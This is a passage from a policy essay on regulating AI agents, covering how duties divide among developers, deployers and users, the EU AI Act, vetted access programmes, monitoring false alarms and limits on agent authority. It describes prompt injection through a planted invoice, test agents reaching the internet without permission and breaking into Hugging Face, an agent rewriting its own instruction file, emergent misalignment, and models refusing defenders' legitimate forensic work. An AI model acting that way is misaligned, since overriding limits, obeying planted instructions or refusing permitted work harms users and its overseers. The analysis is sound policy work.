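The developer also cannot foresee every use, and a test in one setting may reveal little about another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had an agent run an office vending machine. The first version lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

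*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is also wrong to assume one party has both knowledge and control. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them. The businesses that adapt the models are often smaller and less skilled, yet they work in the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own plans best but may not know about weaknesses the developer has already found. Companies keep some of this knowledge to themselves for commercial reasons. Other risks are unknown to everyone because they arise only when one company's model interacts with another company's software. Agents make the problem worse because not even the user can predict what steps they will take.

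### One model behind three products

Suppose a developer sells access to one model through an API. A software firm uses it to build a bookkeeping agent that reads a bakery's invoices and pays them from the bakery's account. Another firm builds a companion app where the model plays a friend who remembers earlier conversations. A third customer connects the model to Auto-GPT and tells it to destroy humanity, as the creator of ChaosGPT did.

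A swindler emails the bakery an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a different account. The developer can test how often its model obeys planted instructions and train it to resist them better. But it probably can't tell from the text passing through its API that the agent is allowed to spend €20,000 without asking anyone. The software firm knows this because it set the limit. It can lower the limit or require approval for new payees, and send the change to all its customers overnight, but it can't retrain the model. The baker knows things that neither company does, such as whether the flour ever arrived. She can refuse a payment if the agent asks her, and she can call the bank afterwards, but she can't find or repair the weakness.

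In the companion app, the model's developer can test how the model responds when someone talks about suicide over weeks of conversation, and can improve those responses. But the developer may not know that a user is fourteen, or that the app's advertising is aimed at lonely teenagers, unless the app's maker passes that information on. The app's maker knows how it advertises and can find out how old its users are. It also chose the companion's personality, has records of months of conversation, and can interrupt a dangerous exchange or withdraw a feature. The user knows how she feels, but she is the person at risk, so a law that relied on her to prevent the harm would not protect her.

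ChaosGPT's user knew exactly what it was for and could have prevented everything by not giving it those goals. No other business was involved between the user and the model's developer. The people who wrote Auto-GPT gave it away and could not know who was running it, so only the developer was left to step in. It could have read the five goals in the requests, refused them and closed the account. But a more careful user could have sent only the separate steps, and the developer would then have seen a question about Soviet bombs without the goal behind it.

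A law that bound only developers would therefore not cover the agent's spending limit or the child's age. In ChaosGPT's case, the only person bound by a law limited to deployers would have been an anonymous hobbyist.

### Rules on models

Regulating models is attractive partly because few companies would have to comply. Wang and colleagues point out that a few firms supply the models that everyone else builds on, and that these firms can still control the systems they release. They also have the skilled staff, data and computers. A regulator can inspect a dozen such companies far more easily than many thousands of app makers.

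One correction by the developer can also reach every product that uses the model. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that repeats sensitive data from its training. Its developer can fix that more reliably than thousands of agent builders each adding a separate filter. Rules on developers would also cover the break-ins of July 2026, which began in a developer's own tests, before there was any product or customer to regulate.

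Wang and colleagues object that rules on models tend to be broad but shallow. A model's uses have so little in common that a single rule for all of them must rely mostly on technical properties, such as the computing power used in training. These are easy to measure but poor guides to harm. A computing threshold could cover a harmless climate model and leave out a small program that spreads false stories. Companies can also change their methods to avoid a technical definition. When the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky.

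That is a good reason not to measure a product's danger by computing power, but a weaker objection to using size to decide which developers must look for dangers. California and New York also use revenue to decide who bears their main duties, which makes the technical threshold less important. However, Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such laws can fail to cover highly capable agents from smaller companies.

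Wang and her co-authors accept technical rules only as a last resort, when rules on uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. They suggest that help with making biological weapons might qualify. A legislature can't wait to see which product causes that harm, because by then it would be too late to prevent it.

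### Rules on uses

Rules on uses start from the harm, and whether a request is harmful usually depends on its context. A question about the lethal dose of a sleeping pill might come from a nurse or from someone planning a poisoning. ChaosGPT's first search, for the most destructive weapon ever built, would have been appropriate in a history lesson. A developer that sees only the request must either guess the purpose or refuse everyone, while a hospital that gives the model to its own nurses knows who is asking and why.

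A rule on uses also lets regulators keep supervising the banks, employers and hospitals they already oversee, and gives organisations little excuse to blame the software. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected of fraud. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected that defence, because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for what the system does.

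Reed's group nevertheless thinks it is a mistake to put the whole burden on the organisation using the AI, because that organisation then becomes liable for risks it can't understand or control. Laws written around a particular activity can also leave gaps. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, could investigate whether the social network X had dealt with the risk of its users encountering illegal AI-generated images, but it could not investigate how the standalone service of the AI chatbot Grok created such images. The law covers only services on which people share content with one another.

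Regulators can reach suppliers through their customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms that outsource work to make sure the supplier discloses problems, cooperates with the regulator and allows access to its premises and data. Suppliers responded by offering special contract terms to financial firms. Under a separate scheme, the British Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, and regulators then supervise that supplier directly. Reed and colleagues expect the main model developers to become candidates for designation.

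This works for a bank, which has bargaining power and a regulator behind it. A two-person company building a companion app can't make a large developer disclose information about its model, so the law has to require the developer to tell the company what it is selling. But foreign governments may object when a regulator tries to supervise their companies, and a developer that sells worldwide could face dozens of conflicting national rules.

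Neither approach is enough by itself, because some dangers exist before anyone has chosen a use for the model and others appear only in the finished product. A statute can contain both kinds of rule if it makes clear who must do what.

### How the EU's AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules for both developers and deployers. It also covers companies outside the EU that sell there, so developers and deployers elsewhere may already be following it.

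The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is the finished product with its interface and tools. It also divides those usually called deployers into two groups. A business that builds a product on someone else's model, like the firm behind the bookkeeping agent, is the "provider" of an AI system. An organisation that uses the product in its work, like the bakery, is a "deployer". Someone who uses AI purely in private life has no deployer duties under the Act, so the creator of ChaosGPT would probably have none.

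Most duties on systems apply only to those classed as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose falls within one of eight areas listed in an annex, including hiring, education and the administration of justice. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and design it to be accurate, robust and secure. The organisation using the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it poses a risk.

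The Act's list of high-risk uses works poorly for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The list doesn't include bookkeeping, and it probably doesn't cover the companion app, however vulnerable its users. It also omits the goal of destroying humanity. An agent's danger depends heavily on its tools and permissions, which a customer can change after buying it without changing its stated purpose.

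Classification is also difficult in practice. In a 2023 study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. The study predates the final text of the Act, but it is still unclear, for example, whether using an agent to train a company's staff on the job counts as vocational training.

The European Commission tried to close one loophole in draft guidelines published in May 2026. Under the draft, a system with many possible uses counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the Commission keeps this wording, many general office agents could fall under the high-risk rules, though a narrowly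 described bookkeeping agent still would not.

### The code of practice for models

The Act separately requires developers to document their models and give information to the businesses that build on them, whatever their customers do with the models. The most capable models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning they could cause serious, large-scale harm across the many products built on them. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

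A voluntary code of practice sets out how the developers of these models can comply. They must look for a range of risks and always assess four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They should test a model as customers will use it, including as an agent with tools, and should restrict it or hold it back if the risk is unacceptable. Developers therefore learn something about later uses before the model is on sale.

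The code mentions safeguards for agents, such as ways of identifying them and monitoring incidents, but each developer decides which are appropriate. Meta refused to sign it in 2025. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, says that developers may rely on such codes to show how they comply with the Act, but that following one does not create a presumption that they do. Gardhouse and colleagues overstate the code's legal weight when they write that following it creates this presumption.

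### When someone changes the purpose

Article 25 of the Act covers products that change hands and are put to a new use. Suppose a recruitment agency buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank job applicants. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of that role. The company that first sold the assistant is no longer the provider of that system. The same applies when someone substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk or puts their own name on it.

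The principle is sound, because the agency made the decision that created the risk. But the agency must now show that the assistant is safe for hiring without ever having seen how it works. The Omnibus therefore requires the original provider to help the agency, including by supplying adequate technical documentation, warning of known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. A provider that breaches these duties can now be fined.

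The original provider is exempt from all of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. That is reasonable for a company that never wanted its assistant used in hiring. But any supplier can add this restriction to its terms, and an agency that ignores it will have duties it can't properly fulfil. A drafter copying Article 25 should at least deny the exemption to a supplier that knows its customers are ignoring the restriction and keeps selling to them.

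Article 25 concerns systems. For changes to the model itself, Commission guidelines of July 2025 set a rule of thumb that anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few businesses that adapt a large model use nearly that much.

### What the delay changed

According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety laws. The official reason is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

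Article 25 belongs to the postponed part, so it will not apply to the recruitment agency for another year. The duties on developers of general-purpose models were not postponed and have applied since August 2025. For now, the Act mainly regulates models, along with a short list of banned practices and some transparency rules, and does not yet strike the balance between regulating models and regulating uses that its drafters intended.

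Some systems will have even longer, because a company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes that design. This arrangement is familiar for machines, but it is harder to apply to an agent whose underlying model may be replaced several times a year. Regulators will have to decide which replacements count as a significant change.

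### Too many hands

Even when all its rules apply, the Act will face what Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem". Several parties shape what an agent does, and none of them has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it. The Act gives each of them duties, but those further down the chain have to manage risks using information from those further up, which may arrive late or be too general. A business may also have a duty to oversee an agent that it lacks the technical means to monitor or override.

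The tools an agent uses, such as a connection to a bank or a browser, often come from companies that provide neither the model nor the system. These companies have hardly any duties under the Act, which deals with them mainly through contracts. A supplier whose tool goes into a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and help it needs. Those who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, and the duty doesn't apply if the agent isn't high-risk.

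Supervision is divided too. The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. It also has sole charge of most systems whose model comes from the same company or group, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains. If a model's developer also builds a bookkeeping agent on it, the AI Office can supervise both. If a separate firm builds the agent, a national authority generally supervises the agent while the AI Office supervises the model. If that agent pays a swindler, each regulator may need records that the other holds. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information in the AI Office or another central body, which would help if that body had enough staff to read it. In late 2025 the AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work, which includes promoting AI.

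### A rule for dividing the duties

Reed and colleagues propose allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk and what it knew, controlled and could have prevented. The organisation using the AI would remain primarily responsible, and suppliers would be responsible for their part. Microsoft, which sells AI services to such organisations, funded the research. The arrangement also makes most sense for the organisations the researchers studied, such as banks and online platforms. A baker or a fourteen-year-old can't be primarily responsible for an AI product, so for consumer products that role should go to the business offering them.

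The proposal also needs a safeguard against deliberate ignorance. Reed's group observes that a firm that monitors its AI carefully collects evidence that regulators can use against it, while a firm that hardly looks can plausibly say it didn't know. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers a better test in its voluntary guidance for companies. It asks each organisation to take on the tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, could develop that ability, or is much better placed than others in the chain. A legislature could make this principle binding.

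A recent EU ban makes such a division in law. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose. It also breaks the ban if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. An organisation using a system breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the forbidden purpose. One advantage of this ban is that everyone can recognise the forbidden result, whereas a wrong payment or a harmful friendship is harder to define.

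A drafter could combine these ideas in the following rule. Each party must guard against the risks it knows of or could readily discover, as far as it can. Where several parties could act, the duty falls on the one that can act most effectively. The deployer is responsible to the regulator for the finished product and cannot transfer that responsibility by contract, but the developer must tell the deployer about known failures and about new ones as they appear. Anyone who changes the model, its tools or its purpose takes on the duties that follow from the change.

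For the three products, the rule would divide the work roughly like this:

| Product | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping agent | Train and test the model against planted instructions; disclose how often it still obeys them | Limit payments and permissions; repair faults in the agent | Check payments the agent submits for approval |
| Companion app | Test long conversations about self-harm; disclose known failures | Find out users' ages; watch for danger; change or withdraw the service | None |
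| ChaosGPT | Refuse openly harmful goals; close the account | The same person as the user | Not set the goal |

A company that both trains the model and sells the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, takes on the duties in the first two columns. When different companies do these jobs, they will be tempted to use the words "most effectively" to blame one another after an accident. Making the deployer answerable gives the regulator a company to start with. The regulator could also publish a standard division of duties for common products so that companies know their share beforehand.

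### Cases the rule leaves open

In ChaosGPT's case, the rule puts the main duty on someone who has never been named, and MJ Rathbun's operator is anonymous too. A legal duty has little effect on a person who doesn't expect to be found. Developers could identify everyone who uses their APIs, but this would reduce the privacy of the many customers who have harmless reasons for staying anonymous. It also might not be enough to stop someone who switches between several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator does.

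Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, creates a different difficulty. The person doing it may not know how the original developer built the model, and the developer may not know it is happening. Wang and colleagues explain that nobody can then cleanly separate what each of them contributed, as an investigator might separate a faulty brake from the rest of a car.

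Fine-tuning can have effects that surprise both the original developer and the person who does it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported that some models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Such fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power, far below the Commission's one-third threshold. The rule would require the person who fine-tuned the model to test it again, including on tasks other than the one they had in mind. It does not settle who is responsible for a fault that neither party could have discovered at reasonable cost.

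Open-weight models are harder still, because the developer loses control of them on release. A rule that ties duties to control would impose few duties on the developer and reward it for giving up control. The Omnibus has the same problem in its ban on intimate images. When people get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, which may require little for an open-source release. A legislature can avoid rewarding the loss of control by attaching duties to the decision to publish. Before releasing the weights, the developer would have to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, since some people who download it will remove them.

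## Controlling who can use a model

A developer that offers its model only through an API can decide whether to answer each customer request. Makers of saws and cars have no comparable control over their products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened this control in 2026, and a legislature could make some of their practices mandatory.

### How the controls work

To use a model through an API, a customer opens an account and receives a key, a long secret code that the customer's software attaches to each request. The developer uses the key to identify which account to bill and which rules to apply. Anyone with a copy of the key can use it, so it doesn't prove who is sending the request.

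AI companies have begun asking for documents to find out who is behind an account. In April 2025 OpenAI announced a check called Verified Organization for businesses that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. The check required a government-issued ID, and each ID could be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies. Dataconomy (2025) suggested that OpenAI may also have wanted to stop rivals from taking its technology.

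Anthropic started checking the identities of some users of its chatbot Claude in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, these users must present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

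Developers can block whole countries too, as OpenAI did with China in the summer of 2024. They can estimate where a request comes from, but they rarely know a user's nationality. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that when the US government barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic took both offline.

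Developers sort a model's functions into tiers, so that any customer can have the model check code for mistakes but only approved customers can have it write a working cyberattack. They also set rate limits, which restrict the damage one account can do by capping the number of requests it can send in a given time.

Automated monitoring checks what customers do within those limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the layers of safeguards on Astra, a model with very strong hacking abilities. OpenAI trains the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, programs that sort activity into acceptable and suspicious, check requests and answers as they pass through. OpenAI also analyses activity afterwards to find misuse that the live checks missed, and makes the model refuse more kinds of requests from accounts it considers risky. In tests with prompts meant to get past the safeguards,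 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still got past the model's own refusals. If monitoring finds misuse, the developer can stop the task, suspend the account or close it.

### Where the idea came from

These controls grew out of a debate about whether AI researchers should publish their models. Most people asked which information to release and which to withhold. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, argued in *Structured Access* (2022) that they should instead ask how to arrange access. A trained model is a file that people can copy, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use it without giving them the file. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building.

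Microsoft researchers who built the chatbot DialoGPT worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could either do nothing with it or find substitute code online and use it without restriction, so partial publication could not separate good uses from bad ones.

OpenAI had more success with GPT-3, a language model it offered only through its own interface. The company allowed uses it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It decided case by case on sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts. OpenAI could see whether customers followed the rules, change the rules later and cut off anyone who broke them.

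Shevlane added that a user who can alter or reproduce a model can remove the limits on its use. A developer therefore has to control copying and modification as well, which is far easier when the model runs on the developer's own machines. Shevlane thought some technical protection was possible for models that run on a customer's computer, but called it "an uphill struggle".

One objection to structured access is that it gives a few companies power over everyone else. Shevlane replied that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it, and that governments can set the rules for access, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. The reply is sound, but it depends on governments setting those rules. Without them, customers of a closed model can neither use it freely nor influence how others use it, and in 2026 the companies still write most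 of the rules themselves.

### The vetted-access programmes of 2026

Developers have done the most to vet users in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. For example, a company that has repaired a flaw in its software may need to attack its own system to test the repair.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how a model's response can depend on the customer's status. In its example, someone asks for a program that exploits a published flaw, to check whether a repair has worked. With ordinary access, the system flags the conversation or refuses to write the exploit and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a vetted defender, the model writes the exploit and a practice server to try it on, but declines a further request to attack a live website. A more permissive model,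 which OpenAI reserved for specialists, carries out that request.

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and in August added two tiers, Blue and Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Blue is for defensive work, while Red also covers authorised attacks and is generally open only to organisations. An individual applying for Blue must be an adult with a paid account, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device used for signing in. OpenAI keeps the extra abilities off until an approved customer turns them on, and customers may not resell them or build them into a product for others.

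Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access allows an organisation to name up to 75 people who may carry out authorised attacks. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and aircraft software. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier together with the US government. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden at every tier.

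Google limits its programme to a trusted group of its cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's background, including its ethical record. Approved organisations may give access only to their own security staff and must track how those staff use it.

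All three companies check who the customer is, restrict access to a stated purpose and forbid customers to pass it on freely. A law based on these practices would therefore require little new of them. It would do more to bind developers without such a programme, and to stop these three from dropping theirs when a competitor offers easier access.

### What false alarms do at scale

Vetting covers a small number of customers, and for everyone else developers rely mainly on automated monitoring. Even very accurate monitoring produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare.

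Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 12,000 people, misuse it. If monitoring detects 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users, it will catch 10,800 misusers and miss 1,200. It will also flag about 1.2 million innocent people, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users will be misusers.

If the developer banned everyone the system flagged, it would shut out about 111 innocent people for each misuser. If false alarms fell at random each week, about 1 innocent user in 20 would receive at least one within a year. A single flag is therefore too weak a reason for a ban, but it can justify a milder, easily reversed step, such as refusing one answer or asking the user to confirm an action.

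Having people review every flag is a limited solution. At five minutes each, 1.2 million cases would take about 100,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 2,500 people, and these reviewers would mostly be reading innocent users' private conversations. Developers can reduce the number of cases by running a second automated check on those flagged by the first, or by monitoring most closely where misuse is more common. The table shows how much this could help, assuming the second check also detects 90% of misusers and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

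| What the developer monitors | Misusers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.2 billion users, 0.1% false alarms | 10,800 | 1,200,000 | 0.9% |
| The same users, after a second check with 1% false alarms | 9,720 | 12,000 | 45% |
| 100,000 users of a hacking tool, of whom 1 in 100 misuses it, 0.1% false alarms | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| The same tool, 5% false alarms | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |

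After the second check, 270 reviewers could spend half an hour on each case. But two automated checks that read the same messages will often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. The last row matters because legitimate security work looks so much like an attack that a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is probably not achievable for it.

These numbers are all invented, though the arithmetic is correct. OpenAI concedes in *Path to Astra* that its monitoring will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security, but it doesn't say how often. Regulators can't judge a monitoring system without knowing how many misusers it misses and how many innocent users it flags, so a law should require developers to measure and report both. It should also require a person to review the evidence before a permanent ban. If someone could be killed,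 the developer should be able to suspend the account immediately and have a person review the decision within a day or so.

### The defenders who were refused

Hugging Face's engineers ran into such false alarms in July 2026 while investigating the attack by OpenAI's test agents. They wanted AI to help them reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code to a model. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to the Hugging Face report quoted by Fortune (2026). The providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

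The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. With AI, Hugging Face completed an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Running the model itself also kept the attackers' data, including the stolen passwords in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advised other companies to have such a model ready before they need it, but added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

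That conclusion is fair, but the episode also shows that safeguards can hinder a victim more than an attacker. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards on the agents that carried out the attack, while the people trying to understand it faced the full safeguards. OpenAI has acknowledged that restricting Astra's hacking abilities will also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

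Vetted access should help if companies get it in advance. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers the kind of work Hugging Face was doing, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. But the attackers spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. A law could require developers to offer emergency access to organisations under attack, with a person on call who can verify the victim and temporarily relax the safeguards. Hospitals, power companies and others that would be hard to replace should be able to register beforehand.

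### What a law could require

Know-your-customer rules have long required banks to verify who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar rules for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked the Biden order behind the reporting duty. The identity checks kept their legal basis, an order Trump signed in January 2021, but they aren't binding until the department issues a final rule.

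The proposal concerned rented computers, so a legislature would have to extend it to customers who only send requests to a model. It would make more sense to match the check to the danger than to demand a passport from everyone who wants help with an essay. Ordinary functions would require only a working account, heavy use through an API would require a verified business or person, and the most dangerous functions would require full vetting.

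The law should name the dangerous abilities that require vetted access, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and leave the technical detail to a regulator that can update it. It should also make developers publish their criteria and decide on applications within a fixed time. Developers currently have wide discretion. In October 2026 Anthropic said it considers factors including the legal environment an applicant works in, the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but they mean that a foreign electricity company's defences may depend on a private American firm's opinion of the company's government.

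Resellers need their own duties because many customers buy access to a model through another company. Anthropic's models, for example, are available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic has largely kept its vetted programme off that service. Anthropic accepts applications from security firms whose own staff use the model and give clients only the finished work, but not yet for products that let clients instruct the model themselves. A law could make the same distinction and require anyone who passes on direct access to check customers as the developer would, report suspected misuse to the developer and cut off an account when the developer has good reason to ask.

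Investigators will also need records, especially of who held an account, what checks the developer made, when the monitoring raised an alarm and how the developer responded. Developers could keep these for several years without storing everyone's conversations for as long. The case for keeping the requests themselves is stronger for dangerous functions, and Anthropic already requires this of most customers in its cyber programme. It plans to let some of them store the data in cloud systems they control, which would be a good compromise for customers that handle other people's secrets.

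Finally, users who lose access need a way to challenge the decision. Anthropic provides an appeal form for banned accounts. OpenAI's procedure seems to have failed at least one customer. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing approved access through a fault that OpenAI acknowledged, reapplying as instructed and being declared ineligible. Support staff replied that they could not restore the earlier approval. This is one person's account, but users clearly face this risk when an automated check makes the final decision.

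The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account and to have qualified staff supervise how complaints about the suspension are handled, not leave them solely to automated systems. The Act was written for services on which people share content with the public, so a business that loses its API key probably can't rely on it. An AI law could give such customers the same rights, while allowing the developer to withhold details that would help someone evade its monitoring.

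### What the checks cost

Identity checks create a store of sensitive documents. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, which holds the IDs and selfies, and it has promised not to train models on them. But one supplier may end up holding documents for customers of many services. The US Government Accountability Office has described such concentration as a systemic concern, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. A law could require the checking company to delete the images soon after confirming a person's identity, leaving the developer with only the result.

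The burden is also heavier for small, new firms. A small firm that tests other companies' security can join Anthropic's Red Team tier without an industry accreditation, but it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and produce evidence of recent work. A new firm must therefore compete for its first year without tools that its established rivals can use. Regulators could reduce this disadvantage by running a shared register of approved defenders, so that a small firm would have to prove its eligibility only once.

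Independent researchers can lose access to a model for testing its safeguards, because the tests involve sending the kind of request that gets an account suspended. A developer could also use its rules to keep out a critic. Shevlane suggested that governments require developers to give outside researchers some minimum level of access. Researchers could send their analysis tools to the developer, which would run them and return the results without giving away the model.

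### Where access control stops

None of these controls affect downloaded copies of open-weight models. Hugging Face benefited from that in July, and an attacker could too. Restrictions on commercial models can therefore keep a dangerous ability from becoming widely available only until somebody publishes an open-weight model that has it. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix their systems.

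Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies would give regulators some control over who uses large open-weight models, since many people who want to run one have to rent the computers. The rules would not cover anyone who owns enough hardware, and a cloud company may know who its customer is without knowing what the customer is running. The law would therefore still need to require developers to test a model for the most dangerous abilities before publishing its weights.

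Stolen and resold keys weaken the controls on closed models because requests made with them appear to come from a customer the developer has vetted. To limit this risk, Anthropic makes keys for Defense Access expire within seven days and bans them in the higher tiers, where customers must sign in by more secure methods. It will extend the ban to Defense Access from 15 December 2026. A law could require similar precautions for dangerous functions and make customers report stolen keys promptly.

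Monitoring is also weaker when someone spreads harmless-looking requests across different accounts. OpenAI has become better at connecting a user's activity across conversations, but it can't see what the same person does with another company's model. Developers could share warnings about suspicious customers, as banks do about fraud. But one false alarm could then shut an innocent person out of every major service, so such a system would need strict limits and a single place to appeal.

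Controls on customers also do not restrict a developer's own experiments. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if they had been in force. Staff and outside testers who use a model without its safeguards should therefore also need approval for a stated purpose, and their employer should keep a record of the approval.

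Even a thoroughly vetted customer can connect a model to the wrong tools, and an identity check won't stop the bakery's agent from paying a swindler. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) point out in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* that two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks.

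## Limiting what autonomous agents may do

The damage an agent can do depends on what it can access as well as on its model's ability. The bakery's bookkeeping agent is risky because it can pay money out of an account. If the software firm let the same model only summarise invoices, the worst result would be a bad summary. A legislature can therefore regulate an agent's authority (the tools, accounts, data and money it can use) as well as its model's ability.

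### The case for regulating authority

After the Hugging Face attack, Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI for a living, argued in Common Dreams that safeguards should match what an AI system has the power to do. He proposed light rules for a program that summarises memos and much stricter ones for an agent that can change live systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed to bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition, but Tsipursky expected developers to spend years debating such definitions. It is much easier to check whether an agent can log in to a payroll database, run code or buy things.

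Organisations also tend to run many agents on one model. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that a weakness in the shared model can affect every agent, so each needs its own authorisation and monitoring.

Authority is harder to define than Tsipursky suggests. An agent with permission to run code can use it for things nobody thought to list, and OpenAI's test agents reached the internet in July without permission. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, many Chinese experts consider American fears of runaway agents overstated because people can always impose computing quotas, credit ceilings and access limits. The July attack is evidence against that view. Limits on authority are most useful against loose instructions, hijacked agents and ordinary mistakes. But if a model is good at breaking into computers, the limits are only as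 strong as the software that enforces them, so regulators still need to know what the model can do.

### What the agent can reach

To pay an invoice, a model writes a request in a set format, naming a tool, an amount and a payee, and the agent software around it carries out the request. That software can check every request against a list of permitted tools and refuse any request for a tool that isn't on it, whatever the model has written. Instructing the model not to make payments is far weaker, because the model may misread the instruction or obey one planted by a swindler. The agent MJ Rathbun could even rewrite its own instruction file. A law should require the software to enforce a limit on any act that could do serious harm.

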